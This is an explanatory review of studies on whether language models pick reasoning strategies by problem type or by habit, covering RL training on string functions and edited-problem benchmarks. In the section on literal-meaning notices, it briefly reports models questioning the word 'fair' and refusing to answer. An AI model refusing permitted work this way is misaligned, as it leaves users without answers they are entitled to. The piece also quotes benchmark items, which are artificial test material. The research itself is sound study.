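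Mixed scored about the same as Mono on familiar problems but did much better on the harder shifts. Pang and Wang trained each model three times, with different random seeds and training samples. The table shows the results on Length Change. The last column divides the score by the share of traces that used derivation. If enumeration earned nothing, this is the average score of the derivation traces.

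| Run | Model | Score | Derivation share | Score ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Mono | 6.0% | 48.0% | 12.5% |
| | Mixed | 25.2% | 91.6% | 27.5% |
| Second | Mono | 5.7% | 46.0% | 12.4% |
| | Mixed | 21.6% | 95.1% | 22.7% |
| Third | Mono | 4.1% | 50.8% | 8.1% |
| | Mixed | 18.3% | 93.2% | 19.6% |

The difference between the models is much larger than the variation between runs, and too large to be explained by the judge's errors. But Mixed's more frequent use of derivation explains only part of its higher score. In the main run, if Mono had used derivation as often as Mixed without getting better at it, its score would have risen from 6.0% to at most 11.5%. Mixed scored 25.2%, so over two thirds of the gain must come from something else. The most likely source is better execution, perhaps because the one-to-one problems gave Mixed practice in undoing changes digit by digit. Another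 possibility is that the problems Mono guessed on were unusually easy to derive.

Pang and Wang tested several other explanations for Mixed's advantage. Harder training seems an unlikely one, because Mixed's training reward lagged only at first and eventually overtook Mono's, and the one-to-one functions are generally easier to reverse by calculation. Undoing the reversal and the added 1 takes a single pass through the string, whereas a function that averages neighbouring digits can leave several possibilities at each position.

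Seeing more kinds of function does not seem to explain Mixed's advantage. The researchers added 18 more many-to-one functions to Mono's training, which gave it as many functions as Mixed, but this did not produce the same improvement. They also trained new versions of both models with a different set of many-to-one functions. Mixed again used derivation more and scored higher on the shifted tests, although both models did better than before because the new functions were easier.

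These controls make it unlikely that difficulty or variety is the main cause. They don't show which feature of the one-to-one problems helped, because those problems both have a single correct answer and ask for only one. Training on many-to-one problems that ask for a single answer would separate the effects of these two features.

### More derivation, lower accuracy

Pang and Wang made one-to-one problems a quarter, a half or three quarters of the training data. Derivation became more common with each increase, but accuracy was highest when these problems made up half the data, so more derivation did not always improve the results.

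To find out why, they examined the answers to 128 shifted problems on which the three models disagreed. The model trained mostly on one-to-one problems made execution errors on 32.8% of the 128 (compared with 24.2% for the balanced model). It also gave too few answers on 11.7%, probably because most of its training problems required only one.

In one of its failures, on the output 119641, the model picked a suitable strategy but stopped partway through. It correctly worked out what the running totals had to satisfy and found the first few. It then wrote that it would find the rest "similarly" and immediately gave the answers 102864 and 926844. These inputs produce 119191 and 119519, which both first differ from 119641 at the fourth digit.

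### Why a reward for answers can favour derivation

Pang and Wang explain these results by how much each strategy narrows the search. Let Y be the set of possible answers and Y* the set of correct ones. Finding a correct answer then requires

D = log(|Y| / |Y*|)

bits of information, with the logarithm in base 2. In the running-total example, D = log₂(1,000/8), or about 7 bits. Working out that a total must end in one of two digits cuts ten possibilities to two and provides 2.3 bits, so three such steps are enough. Ruling out one wrong string of 1,000 provides little more than a thousandth of a bit.

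If a trace has T tokens and each token chooses among at most b options, the trace can provide at most T log b bits, so success requires T log b ≥ D. This condition is easy to meet, since identifying a ten-digit string takes at most 33 bits and Mono could write up to 8,192 tokens. The token limit still matters in practice because enumeration uses tokens inefficiently. If each guess and check took 40 tokens, Mono would have room for about 200 guesses, which would usually be enough for an output like 196 but far too few for 119641.

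The second part of the theory explains how a reward for the final answer can affect the steps before it. Let p(sₜ) be the probability that the model will succeed from the partial trace sₜ. The next token changes this probability by

Δpₜ = p(sₜ₊₁) − p(sₜ)

Over the whole trace, these changes add up to R − p(s₀), where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Pang and Wang show that in standard reinforcement learning, the expected update gives each token credit equal to its Δpₜ. A derivation step that raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6 gets a credit of 0.4, while a failed guess that barely changes the chance gets almost none. Their training method, GRPO, scores a whole trace by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem. With enough attempts, it pushes the model on average in the same direction as this token-level credit.

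By this account, one-to-one problems encourage derivation because guessing rarely works on them. Only one of 10,000 possible inputs gives a particular four-digit output. With some many-to-one functions, many inputs give the same output, so guesses earn a reward more often.

Pang and Wang tested the theory in two further experiments. In one, they reduced the maximum response length during training from about 8,000 to 5,000 tokens. In the other, they added restrictions on individual digits (for example, the first could not be 1, 3, 4 or 7), which leaves fewer correct answers. Both changes increased derivation on the shifted problems, as the theory predicts, but improved accuracy less consistently. Mixed still had the best results overall.

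In this theory, the credit a step receives depends on whether it makes this particular model more likely to succeed, so the same training would favour enumeration wherever guessing worked better than derivation. The theory doesn't predict what the model will do on a new kind of problem. If derivation works throughout training, the model can learn to use it everywhere without learning when it is useful.

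### Results outside string functions

Pang and Wang also tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks without further training. The original model averaged 35.1%, Mono 35.9% and Mixed 39.8%. These averages weight every benchmark equally, although three are very small (30 questions each in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and 40 in AMC 2023). Mixed got seven more of those 100 questions right than Mono, which accounts for 87% of the gap between their averages. Among the larger benchmarks, Mixed got seven more right on Minerva Math, which has 272 questions, but seven fewer on MATH-500. Each model answered each question only once, so the results provide little evidence that the strategy carried over to mathematics.

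Individual traces show more about how the models differ. One AIME problem asks for every base b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Mixed rewrote the condition as b + 7 dividing 56, listed all the divisors of 56, and found both bases, 21 and 49. Mono set up an equivalent equation, incorrectly reduced it to the divisors of 7, and found only 49. On a long polynomial division, Mixed lost track after two steps and answered 0, while Mono finished correctly. Pang and Wang conclude that Mixed is better at preserving a problem's structure and Mono at long calculations, but they base this on selected examples.

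The researchers tried a similar idea in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. When a 3-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary puzzles, its success rate reached 24% and then fell below 10%. When half the puzzles had a tight limit on moves, the rate climbed to about 30%. The game has no clear equivalent of derivation and enumeration, so the experiment can't show whether the model changed strategy.

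### A better choice or a stronger habit?

Mixed's higher share of derivation could reflect better selection, which would move it closer to P(s | t, c) = P(s | t), or a fixed habit of deriving, which would move it closer to P(s | t, c) = P(s). Pang and Wang's results can't distinguish the two, because derivation is the better strategy on all of their tests, both familiar and shifted.

Research on schoolchildren shows how repeating a trained strategy can look like choosing one to fit the problem. Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten (2018), in *Training Can Increase Students’ Choices for Written Solution Strategies and Performance*, distinguish how often a person uses a strategy from whether it suits the problem. They gave 147 Dutch pupils with below-average mathematics scores three short sessions of division practice. Half had to write down their calculations and received help doing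 so. The others could work as they liked and learned only whether their answers were right. Both groups wrote down considerably more calculations afterwards and improved by similar amounts. Mental calculation had been much less accurate for such pupils, so writing more was enough to raise their scores, whether or not they had become better at judging when to write calculations down.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model stop starting many solutions that it could still finish if given the first step. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so they could measure the share that the model found in 320 attempts at each puzzle. During one training run, this share fell from 33.7% to 11.1%, while accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%.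 For openings the model rarely used, supplying just the first number and operation raised its completion rate from 1.8% to 21.2%.

Zhou and Li studied opening moves, which are narrower than strategies, but researchers could use the same method on Mono. They could give Mono the first line of a derivation on Length Change problems and measure how much its score rose. A score close to Mixed's would suggest that Mono could carry out derivations on these problems and had mainly failed to choose that strategy.

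Some evidence suggests habit. The share of derivation rose steadily with the proportion of one-to-one problems, even when accuracy fell, which would be expected if those problems strengthened a general preference for derivation. However, a probe could predict Mono's strategy before its trace began, but could predict Mixed's only after the trace had analysed the function. Mixed may therefore use more information about the problem, although a model can analyse a function carefully and still use derivation every time.

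Tests from other studies also tend to reward avoiding enumeration. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes solved brainteasers by brute force when a shorter, more insightful solution existed. Ai2, an AI research institute, describes a mathematics test that requires replacing exhaustive enumeration with a clever way of counting. A model that avoided enumeration whenever possible could do well on both tests without judging what each problem required.

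A stronger test would add functions for which enumeration works better. For example, a function could accept only two-digit inputs and put them through several rounds of squaring and discarding digits. Working backwards would mean following many branches, while trying every input would take at most 100 checks. The prompts and code should look as much like the existing problems as possible, so that the model could not recognise the new functions by their format.

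Both kinds of function would need easy and hard versions, because Mono tended to guess when problems became harder. On a hard problem that suited enumeration, it could choose the right strategy just because the problem was hard. The table shows what three idealised models would do.

| How the model selects | Derivation works better, easy | Derivation works better, hard | Enumeration works better, easy | Enumeration works better, hard |
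|---|---|---|---|---|
| By problem type | Derives | Derives | Enumerates | Enumerates |
| Always derives | Derives | Derives | Derives | Derives |
| Derives until problems get hard | Derives | Enumerates | Derives | Enumerates |

Pang and Wang tested only the first two columns of choices. In those columns, Mono most resembles the third model. The first two models make the same choices there, so the tests cannot show which of them Mixed resembles. Testing easy problems that suit enumeration would be the most informative, because only a model that chooses its strategy by problem type would enumerate on them.

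## Problems edited so that the usual method no longer works

Pang and Wang's tests contained no problems on which the trained method was the wrong choice. One way to create such problems is to edit familiar ones so that the problem type changes but almost all of the wording, including the surface cue, stays the same. A model that selects its method by problem type should then switch to another method, while one that selects by surface cue should keep using the usual one. Luchins used the same idea in the water-jar problem that could not be solved with the practised routine.

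In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of two cars that start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The usual way to find when they meet is to divide the distance by the combined speed, which gives about 2.3 hours. In the edited version the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet, but a model that reacts to the familiar wording will still divide.

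### Simple and hard edits of the same problem

In early 2025, Huang, Guo and colleagues applied this idea to competition mathematics in *MATH-Perturb*. Twelve PhD students made two edited versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a large collection of American competition problems. After a *simple* edit, usually a change of numbers, the original method still works. A *hard* edit is also small, but the original method should no longer solve the problem. A student might raise the degree of a polynomial or remove a symmetry that the original solution relied on. Both edits had to change the answer, so that a model could not succeed by recalling the old one.

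The simple edits are a control for how much a score falls just because a problem is new. A second annotator checked every answer, and the researchers reviewed every problem on which the answer from o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, differed from the answer key. To test whether the hard edits still resembled their originals, they used edited problems to search for their sources among all 279 originals. The correct source almost always ranked first, nearly as often for hard edits as for simple ones.

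| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits | Errors on hard edits that repeat the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 14 of 263 |

The scores of MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, show recall of individual problems. The model solved 32.3% of the originals from MATH's training portion but only 7.3% of their simple edits. On problems from the test portion, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the simple edits. By contrast, o1-mini did as well on simple edits as on originals, so recall of individual problems does not explain its lower score on hard edits.

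All 18 models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the unedited problems have since become so easy that they no longer separate the leading models. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a subset of MATH, Gemini 3 Pro led with 96.4% in January 2026. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. The hard edits may also be easy for current models, so these scores are best read as describing early reasoning models.

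### A harder problem or the wrong method?

The main objection to this kind of test is that an edit that rules out the usual method also makes the problem harder. Huang and colleagues asked their annotators for edited problems that required "harder problem-solving skills". A model could therefore choose a suitable new method but make a mistake in carrying it out, and its score would fall even though it chose correctly.

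The size of the drop doesn't show whether a model is repeating a trained method or the problems have simply become harder. The 17% relative drop for o1-mini on hard edits could come from added difficulty alone. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote mathematics problems to make them more difficult, and scores fell by 22% on average relative to the originals.

When a model gets an edited problem wrong, an answer that would have been right for the original problem is better evidence that the model is repeating a trained pattern than some other wrong answer would be. Difficulty alone can lead to almost any wrong answer, but it doesn't make that particular answer more likely than the others.

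Huang and colleagues edited a problem in which three of ten people at a round table are picked at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12, because 10 of the 120 possible groups of three are consecutive. In the hard edit, the three present in a specific order, and the problem is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit between the other two, which happens in 20 of the 720 possible ordered selections, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet observed that all three must sit together, counted groups as in the original solution and answered 1/12.

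Claude solved the problem in ten of 20 attempts, and three of its ten failures had this cause. The old method may still work here, because a solver could keep it and multiply 1/12 by the one-in-three chance that the person in the middle presents second. Claude may therefore have overlooked a condition rather than chosen an unsuitable strategy.

Another example starts from a problem that asks for all integers n for which ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The edited version replaces the divisors 4 and 2 with 9 and 3, and asks only for the smallest n. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found the values 10 and 13 but gave both, as if the question still asked for all of them. Huang and colleagues count this as memorisation, which is plausible, but the model's method was fine, and it carried over the form of the answer rather than a strategy.

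They inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Even if they inspected 20 for each model, the uncertainty is large (roughly 22–61% for o1-mini and 11–47% for Claude). The analysis covered hard edits that a model failed after solving an easier version, of which there were 56 for o1-mini and 115 for Claude. The estimates therefore imply about 22 memorisation errors for o1-mini and 29 for Claude, or 8% and 10% of all the hard edits, so o1-mini's higher share doesn't mean that it repeated old solutions more often. As models make fewer errors of other kinds, memorisation accounts for a larger share of those that remain.

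Counting answers that match the original problem's answer requires less judgement. o1-mini gave nine such answers, 15% of its errors and 3% of the hard edits. The count misses cases like the one with 10 and 13, and cases where the old method gives a new wrong answer because the numbers have changed. It may also include a few coincidences. The models did not recite old solutions word for word, since the text of nearly every response differed from the same model's response to the original problem.

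Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution just before the hard edit. With this example, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. Huang and colleagues attribute the new failures to the misleading example, but o1-mini's answers vary between attempts, so a second run without any example would also have changed some results. An unrelated example from the same subject makes a better comparison. Replacing it with the original problem and solution raised o1-mini's score from 76.0% to 78.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 40.9% to 49.5%, which suggests that many hard edits still require part of the old method.

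### Repeated answers in medicine and probability

Some studies mainly measure how often a model repeats its original answer after the problem is edited. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of medical cases covering 49 diseases. The edited case in each pair keeps most of the original's details but replaces the findings that distinguish one disease from a similar one, which changes the correct diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% of them valid. The main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly repeats that diagnosis on the edited case.

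GPT-5 kept the original diagnosis after the edit in 52% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. GPT-5 changed to the correct diagnosis in only 29% of the pairs and gave a different wrong diagnosis in the other 19%. If the edited cases were merely harder, its errors should have been more spread out across the possible wrong diagnoses.

But the original diagnosis, though wrong after the edit, is still plausible. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally probable, and the edit left most of the evidence for the first one in place. A model could consider all the evidence and still give too little weight to the new findings. The study also measures whether a model keeps the original diagnosis, which it could reach by several strategies.

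When a model gives the original problem's answer to an edited version, this is weaker evidence of memorisation if there are few possible answers. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant in which the contestant should not switch, and several models still recommended switching. A memorised pattern would produce this answer, but with only two options, a model that misunderstood the variant for another reason would usually give it too.

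### Edits that make the problem easier

If the edited problem is easier than the original, difficulty can't explain a model's failure to solve it. For *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote 80 such puzzles based on ten classic ones. In one, the solver must measure exactly 3 gallons, and one of the available jugs holds 3 gallons. In another, the solver must say which of 12 coins is heavier, although the puzzle states that all of them are identical.

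The puzzles test whether models trained to reason at length are worse at accepting a plain answer. Several of the models can run with long reasoning on or off, so the same model can be compared in both modes. The table shows their accuracy on the puzzles.

| Model | Long reasoning off | Long reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
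| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Three of the four models did much worse when they reasoned at length. The traces suggest that this happened because the models overruled conditions stated in the problems. For example, in a puzzle about a pair of rabbits described as permanently infertile, a reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and calculated the Fibonacci sequence, which solves the well-known version.

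Jang and colleagues also edited 84 mathematics problems, 34 of them from AIME. Qwen3-32B with long reasoning solved 72.8% of the original AIME problems but only 29.6% of the edited ones. When the researchers stopped its reasoning after 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its score rose to 51.5% on the edited problems and fell to 28.7% on the originals. This fits the idea that longer reasoning led the model back to a familiar solution. But on the edited MATH problems, o4-mini improved from 26.5% to 38.5% with more reasoning effort.

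The mathematics results are less reliable than the puzzle results because some of the edited problems are faulty. GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits, o4-mini filtered them and a person checked them, yet three of the six published examples have mistakes:

- One answer key accepts x = −1 as a solution of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, although it makes the denominator zero.
- In another, the letters a to i stand for the numbers 1 to 9, and a to f are consecutive. The key gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/ghi, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 1/84.
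- The last asks for the least value of a + b where b can be any number above 1, so there is no least value.

A model that solved the first two correctly would lose marks. If such mistakes in the answer key are common in the full set, they explain part of the gap between the original and edited problems. They don't explain why stopping the reasoning early helped, because both conditions used the same answer key.

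### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, spends three days in town and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the lookalike, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday.

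They gave 30 such pairs to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. A hundred people each answered three riddles and three lookalikes. The researchers recorded whether each response was correct and whether it was *inventive* (treating the question as a trick) or *literal* (taking it at face value). An LLM judge labelled the models' responses and agreed well with a human coder. The figures for individual models below are statistical estimates that allow for differences between riddles.

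| Solver | Riddles correct | Lookalikes correct | Inventive on riddles | Inventive on lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 97.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 92.8% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 97.7% | 77.8% |

People found the lookalikes much easier than the riddles, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the models' lower scores. The study also records the models' strategy directly rather than inferring it from accuracy. When models got a lookalike wrong, they had treated it as a trick 90.8% of the time.

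The average model responded to the problem type to some extent. Removing the trick while leaving the wording almost unchanged lowered its share of inventive answers by 33 percentage points. The share would have stayed the same if the model had chosen its strategy only by the riddle-like form. The share fell by 52 points for people and by 94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least one model of this generation chose its strategy on these questions almost entirely by what they required. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell by only 20 points.

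To test how well models remembered the original riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the lookalike. But a model that remembered a riddle didn't always give the same answer to the lookalike. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both completed 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, yet they had the best and the worst scores on the lookalikes.

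Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used extended reasoning, so the scores may not apply to the same models when they think before answering. Evidence from Jang and colleagues suggests that more thinking could make the results better or worse. The study also has no plainly worded questions, with or without a trick, so it can't show how much of the inventive reasoning on lookalikes comes from their riddle-like form and how much from a general tendency to look for tricks.

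### Edited questions about images

Yan and colleagues' tests include 57 pairs of image questions, many based on famous optical illusions. One image shows a column of identical diamonds, each shaded darker towards the top. The original question asks whether the whole image seems to get darker towards the bottom, and the answer is yes. The edited question asks the same about each diamond, and the answer is no.

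Across 17 model configurations, accuracy fell by an average of 35 percentage points. GPT-4o dropped from 87.0% to 14.7% and o1 from 90.2% to 18.6%. Each model's two scores add up to roughly 100%, as they would if it gave the same answer to both versions of every yes-or-no question, because it would then be wrong on the edit whenever it was right on the original. The questions may not all be yes-or-no, but the scores suggest that these models often answered the famous question and ignored the change.

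The models' responses support this reading. The OpenAI models were more likely to name the illusion that an image came from, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually didn't, and lost less accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 63.2% on the original questions to 38.2% on the edited ones. Recognising the source of an image thus helped on the original question and hurt on the edited one. Poor image perception would explain low scores on both versions, but not such high scores on the original and such low scores on the edited version.

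### Does the model suspect a typing error?

Many of these errors could instead come from a model trying to be helpful. Someone who reads that two cars are driving away from each other, and is then asked when they will meet, may reasonably conclude that the writer made a mistake and answer the question the writer probably meant. A model that did this would have noticed the change and understood what the edited problem required, so its answer would be weak evidence of how it selects strategies.

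Jang and colleagues found reasoning traces in which models attributed an unusual condition to a typing or translation error. In one, the model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. It treated that statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Researchers can test this explanation by telling the model that there is no error. Yan and colleagues put a notice before each question saying that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning. On 158 pairs of text problems, mostly children's puzzles in Chinese, models scored 52 points lower on the edited problems than on the originals without the notice, and 47 points lower with it. The notice raised o1's accuracy on edited problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, compared with 86.1% on the originals. On image problems, the average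 gap shrank from 35 points to 31.5.

The notice is an imperfect test, partly because it could make models too strict. With it, Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%, and Yan and colleagues found that models sometimes questioned the definition of an ordinary word such as "fair" and refused to answer. The notice did help on the 32 text problems that have no solution, raising o1's score from 13.8% to 26.9%, even though guaranteeing that a problem is correct could mislead a model by suggesting that a solution exists.

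Jang and colleagues tried three versions of a similar hint with Qwen3-32B. Its score on the edited AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, still far below its 72.8% on the originals. Suspected errors therefore seem to explain some of the failures in both studies, but not most of them. A model might disbelieve the notice, but it would then be rejecting two explicit statements in favour of a familiar problem.

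Human answers provide another test of this explanation, because if the lookalike riddles read like misprints, people should suspect a misprint too. In *The Riddle Riddle*, people took them at face value in 88% of their answers, without any notice. But the comparison favours people in two ways. The researchers excluded responses from participants who already knew the riddle, so few of those who remained could have given a remembered answer instead of the plain one. Each person also saw riddles and lookalikes in the same session, which may have made it clear that some questions had no trick, whereas the models saw each question separately. It would be fairer to teach people the original riddles first and then give them one lookalike each.

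The form of the edit also affects how to interpret a wrong answer. Replacing the word "towards" with "away from" makes the question odd, and a misprint could easily have the same effect. The edit to the round-table problem adds a condition about the order of the presenters, and the resulting question makes sense. No reader would mistake the new condition for a typing error, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet most likely failed to take it into account when it answered 1/12.

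## Tests with rare and invented rules

Another test keeps the reasoning the same but changes how common the rule is. Adding two numbers takes the same steps in base 9 as in base 10, but training data contains far more base-10 sums. A model that has learned the general procedure should do about equally well in both. Because the prompt states the unusual rule, the model has little reason to treat it as a misprint, as it might when someone edits a familiar problem so that the usual method fails.

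### Familiar tasks under changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on eleven tasks under both the usual rules and changed ones. The changed versions included addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, a programming language that counted list positions from 1 instead of 0, and chess games that began with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 9, 14 + 27 is 42 instead of 41, because 4 + 7 makes one nine and two ones.

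A model could also fail because it ignored or misread the new rule, so each task came with a *comprehension check*, a much simpler question under the same rule. For base 9, the check asked which number follows a given one (20 follows 18, for example).

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did consistently worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 mostly passed the comprehension checks, so misreading the rule explains few of its errors. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it in bases 9, 11 and 16.

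As with edited problems, the unfamiliar version may simply be harder. Wu and colleagues note that base 11 needs an extra digit and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. But difficulty doesn't explain well why models do better in base 16 than in base 11, because base 16 needs six extra digits and base 11 only one.

A changed rule can also lead a model to use a different strategy. In one task, the model had to name a note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A solver who knows the melody as a pattern of steps in a scale can apply it to any key. Another might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step of reasoning. That extra step could explain lower accuracy in the unusual key, although relying on it may itself be a sign that the model depends on the familiar version.

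Models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones too, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) make a similar argument about newer models in *Beyond Memorization*, treating memorisation as the extreme case of matching a task to a familiar template.

### A scale from American state law

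Tests can draw both common and rare rules from existing law, because American states often have different rules for the same legal question. Most states will enforce a reasonable *noncompete agreement*, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor, but California enforces almost none.

*Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* (Doyle and Tucker, 2026) used such disagreements to compare three kinds of rule. Most states have adopted the *majority* rule, a few have adopted the *minority* rule, and none has adopted the *hypothetical* rule. The study covers damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements, with 8 to 12 sets of facts in each area. Each prompt told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, and gave it one rule and one set of facts. Doyle and Tucker kept the instructions the same and chose facts for which the outcome depended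 on the rule.

Models were most accurate with majority rules, less accurate with hypothetical rules, and least accurate with minority rules. Accuracy therefore did not fall steadily as rules became rarer, since hypothetical rules, which no state has adopted, should be the rarest in training data. Doyle and Tucker suggest that a common rule may interfere with an uncommon one that contradicts it.

Interference alone doesn't explain the order, because a hypothetical rule can contradict the majority rule too. One possible reason is that mentioning a minority rule makes a model more likely to apply the majority rule, because legal writing often discusses the two together. A hypothetical rule wouldn't have that association. But the hypothetical rules may also be easier to apply, and states may prefer majority rules partly because they are simple. Testing people who know none of the rules would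 show whether all three kinds are equally difficult.

The number of states that follow a rule is also an imperfect measure of how often the rule appears in training data. California's rule on noncompete agreements is a minority rule, but people may write about it more than about the majority rule in several smaller states.

### Frequencies counted in the training text

Researchers can avoid guessing how often a rule appeared in training by picking invented rules at random from a set so large that most of them cannot have appeared there. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) makes this argument, but its puzzles come from only 78,786 possible languages, too few for the argument to apply.

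In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead counted words and phrases in a searchable collection of training text for OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on common and rare versions of four tasks, with and without a written trace.

| Task | Common, with trace | Rare, with trace | Common, answer only | Rare, answer only |
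|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 82.0% | 25.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Calculating a formula | 89.8% | 39.3% | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| Counting fruit in a list | 43.1% | 19.2% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Capitalising book titles | 26.7% | 53.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |

The rare versions of the first three tasks were also harder. The rare mathematics problems and formulas used larger numbers, decimals or binary, and the rare lists were longer and contained less common fruit. Replacing apples with pitangas in a list of the same length would separate frequency from difficulty. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. The models it tested designed simple abstract machines correctly in 84–90% of problems from public sources, and accuracy fell by 30–64% on new ones, but many of the new problems also combined several constraints.

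Li, Chen and colleagues argue that writing a trace makes the model depend more on familiar patterns, because it widened the accuracy gap between common and rare versions. On formulas, the gap grew from 22.0 to 50.5 points. But the model also started from a much higher score when it wrote a trace. As a share of its score on the common version, the loss was smaller with a trace (56%) than without one (66%).

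The results on book titles show more clearly that familiarity can help one strategy and not another. The common task was to capitalise a title in the usual way, and the rare one was to capitalise the first letter of its last word. OLMo 2 could often recall how a well-known title is written when it answered without a reasoning trace. When it worked through the title step by step, it did much worse on the common task than on the rare one.

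To find out how familiar phrases affect individual steps, Li, Chen and colleagues calculated a memorisation score for each token in selected steps. For a token x, they took the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point, x₁ to x₂₀, and calculated

local score(x) = ρ({P(xᵢ | p)}, {f(w, xᵢ)})

Here p is all the text so far, and w is the longest run of words just before x that also precedes x somewhere in the training text. f counts how often xᵢ follows w in the training text. The rank correlation ρ is high when the model's preferences match those frequencies. Two similar scores measure associations with words in the question and with words earlier in the trace.

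In one trace, the model went through a list item by item and then wrongly wrote that "pitanga" was "appearing 5" times. The local score for "5" was 0.81, while the score for words in the question was 0.03. The model had chosen a sensible strategy, but a common phrase may have interfered as the model carried it out.

Across the four tasks, the local score was the highest of the three for 44–67% of wrong tokens. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones on common problems, but lower scores on rare problems. This is consistent with the same habits helping on familiar problems and causing errors on unfamiliar ones. The scores are correlations, though, and common continuations are often reasonable. The highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a random token.

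### Stating the rule or showing examples

A model may know how to apply a rule but fail to work out what the rule is. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) separates these two abilities with nine altered versions of arithmetic. One makes every result negative, so 123 + 10 becomes −133. Another swaps two digits in the question and again in the result. A program generates new problems for each test, so a model cannot have memorised the answers.

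The models saw solved examples, a description of the rule, both, or neither. With neither, the four models below scored 19–20%, about the share of problems where ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer.

| Model | 512 examples, no description | Description, no examples | Description and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 65.2% | 83.5% | 86.6% |
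| GPT-4o-mini | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |

Every model except GPT-5 did better with one description of the rule than with 512 examples. Much of their difficulty was therefore in finding the rule. GPT-5 scored 96.4%, so a strong model can apply most of these unfamiliar rules when it has enough information.

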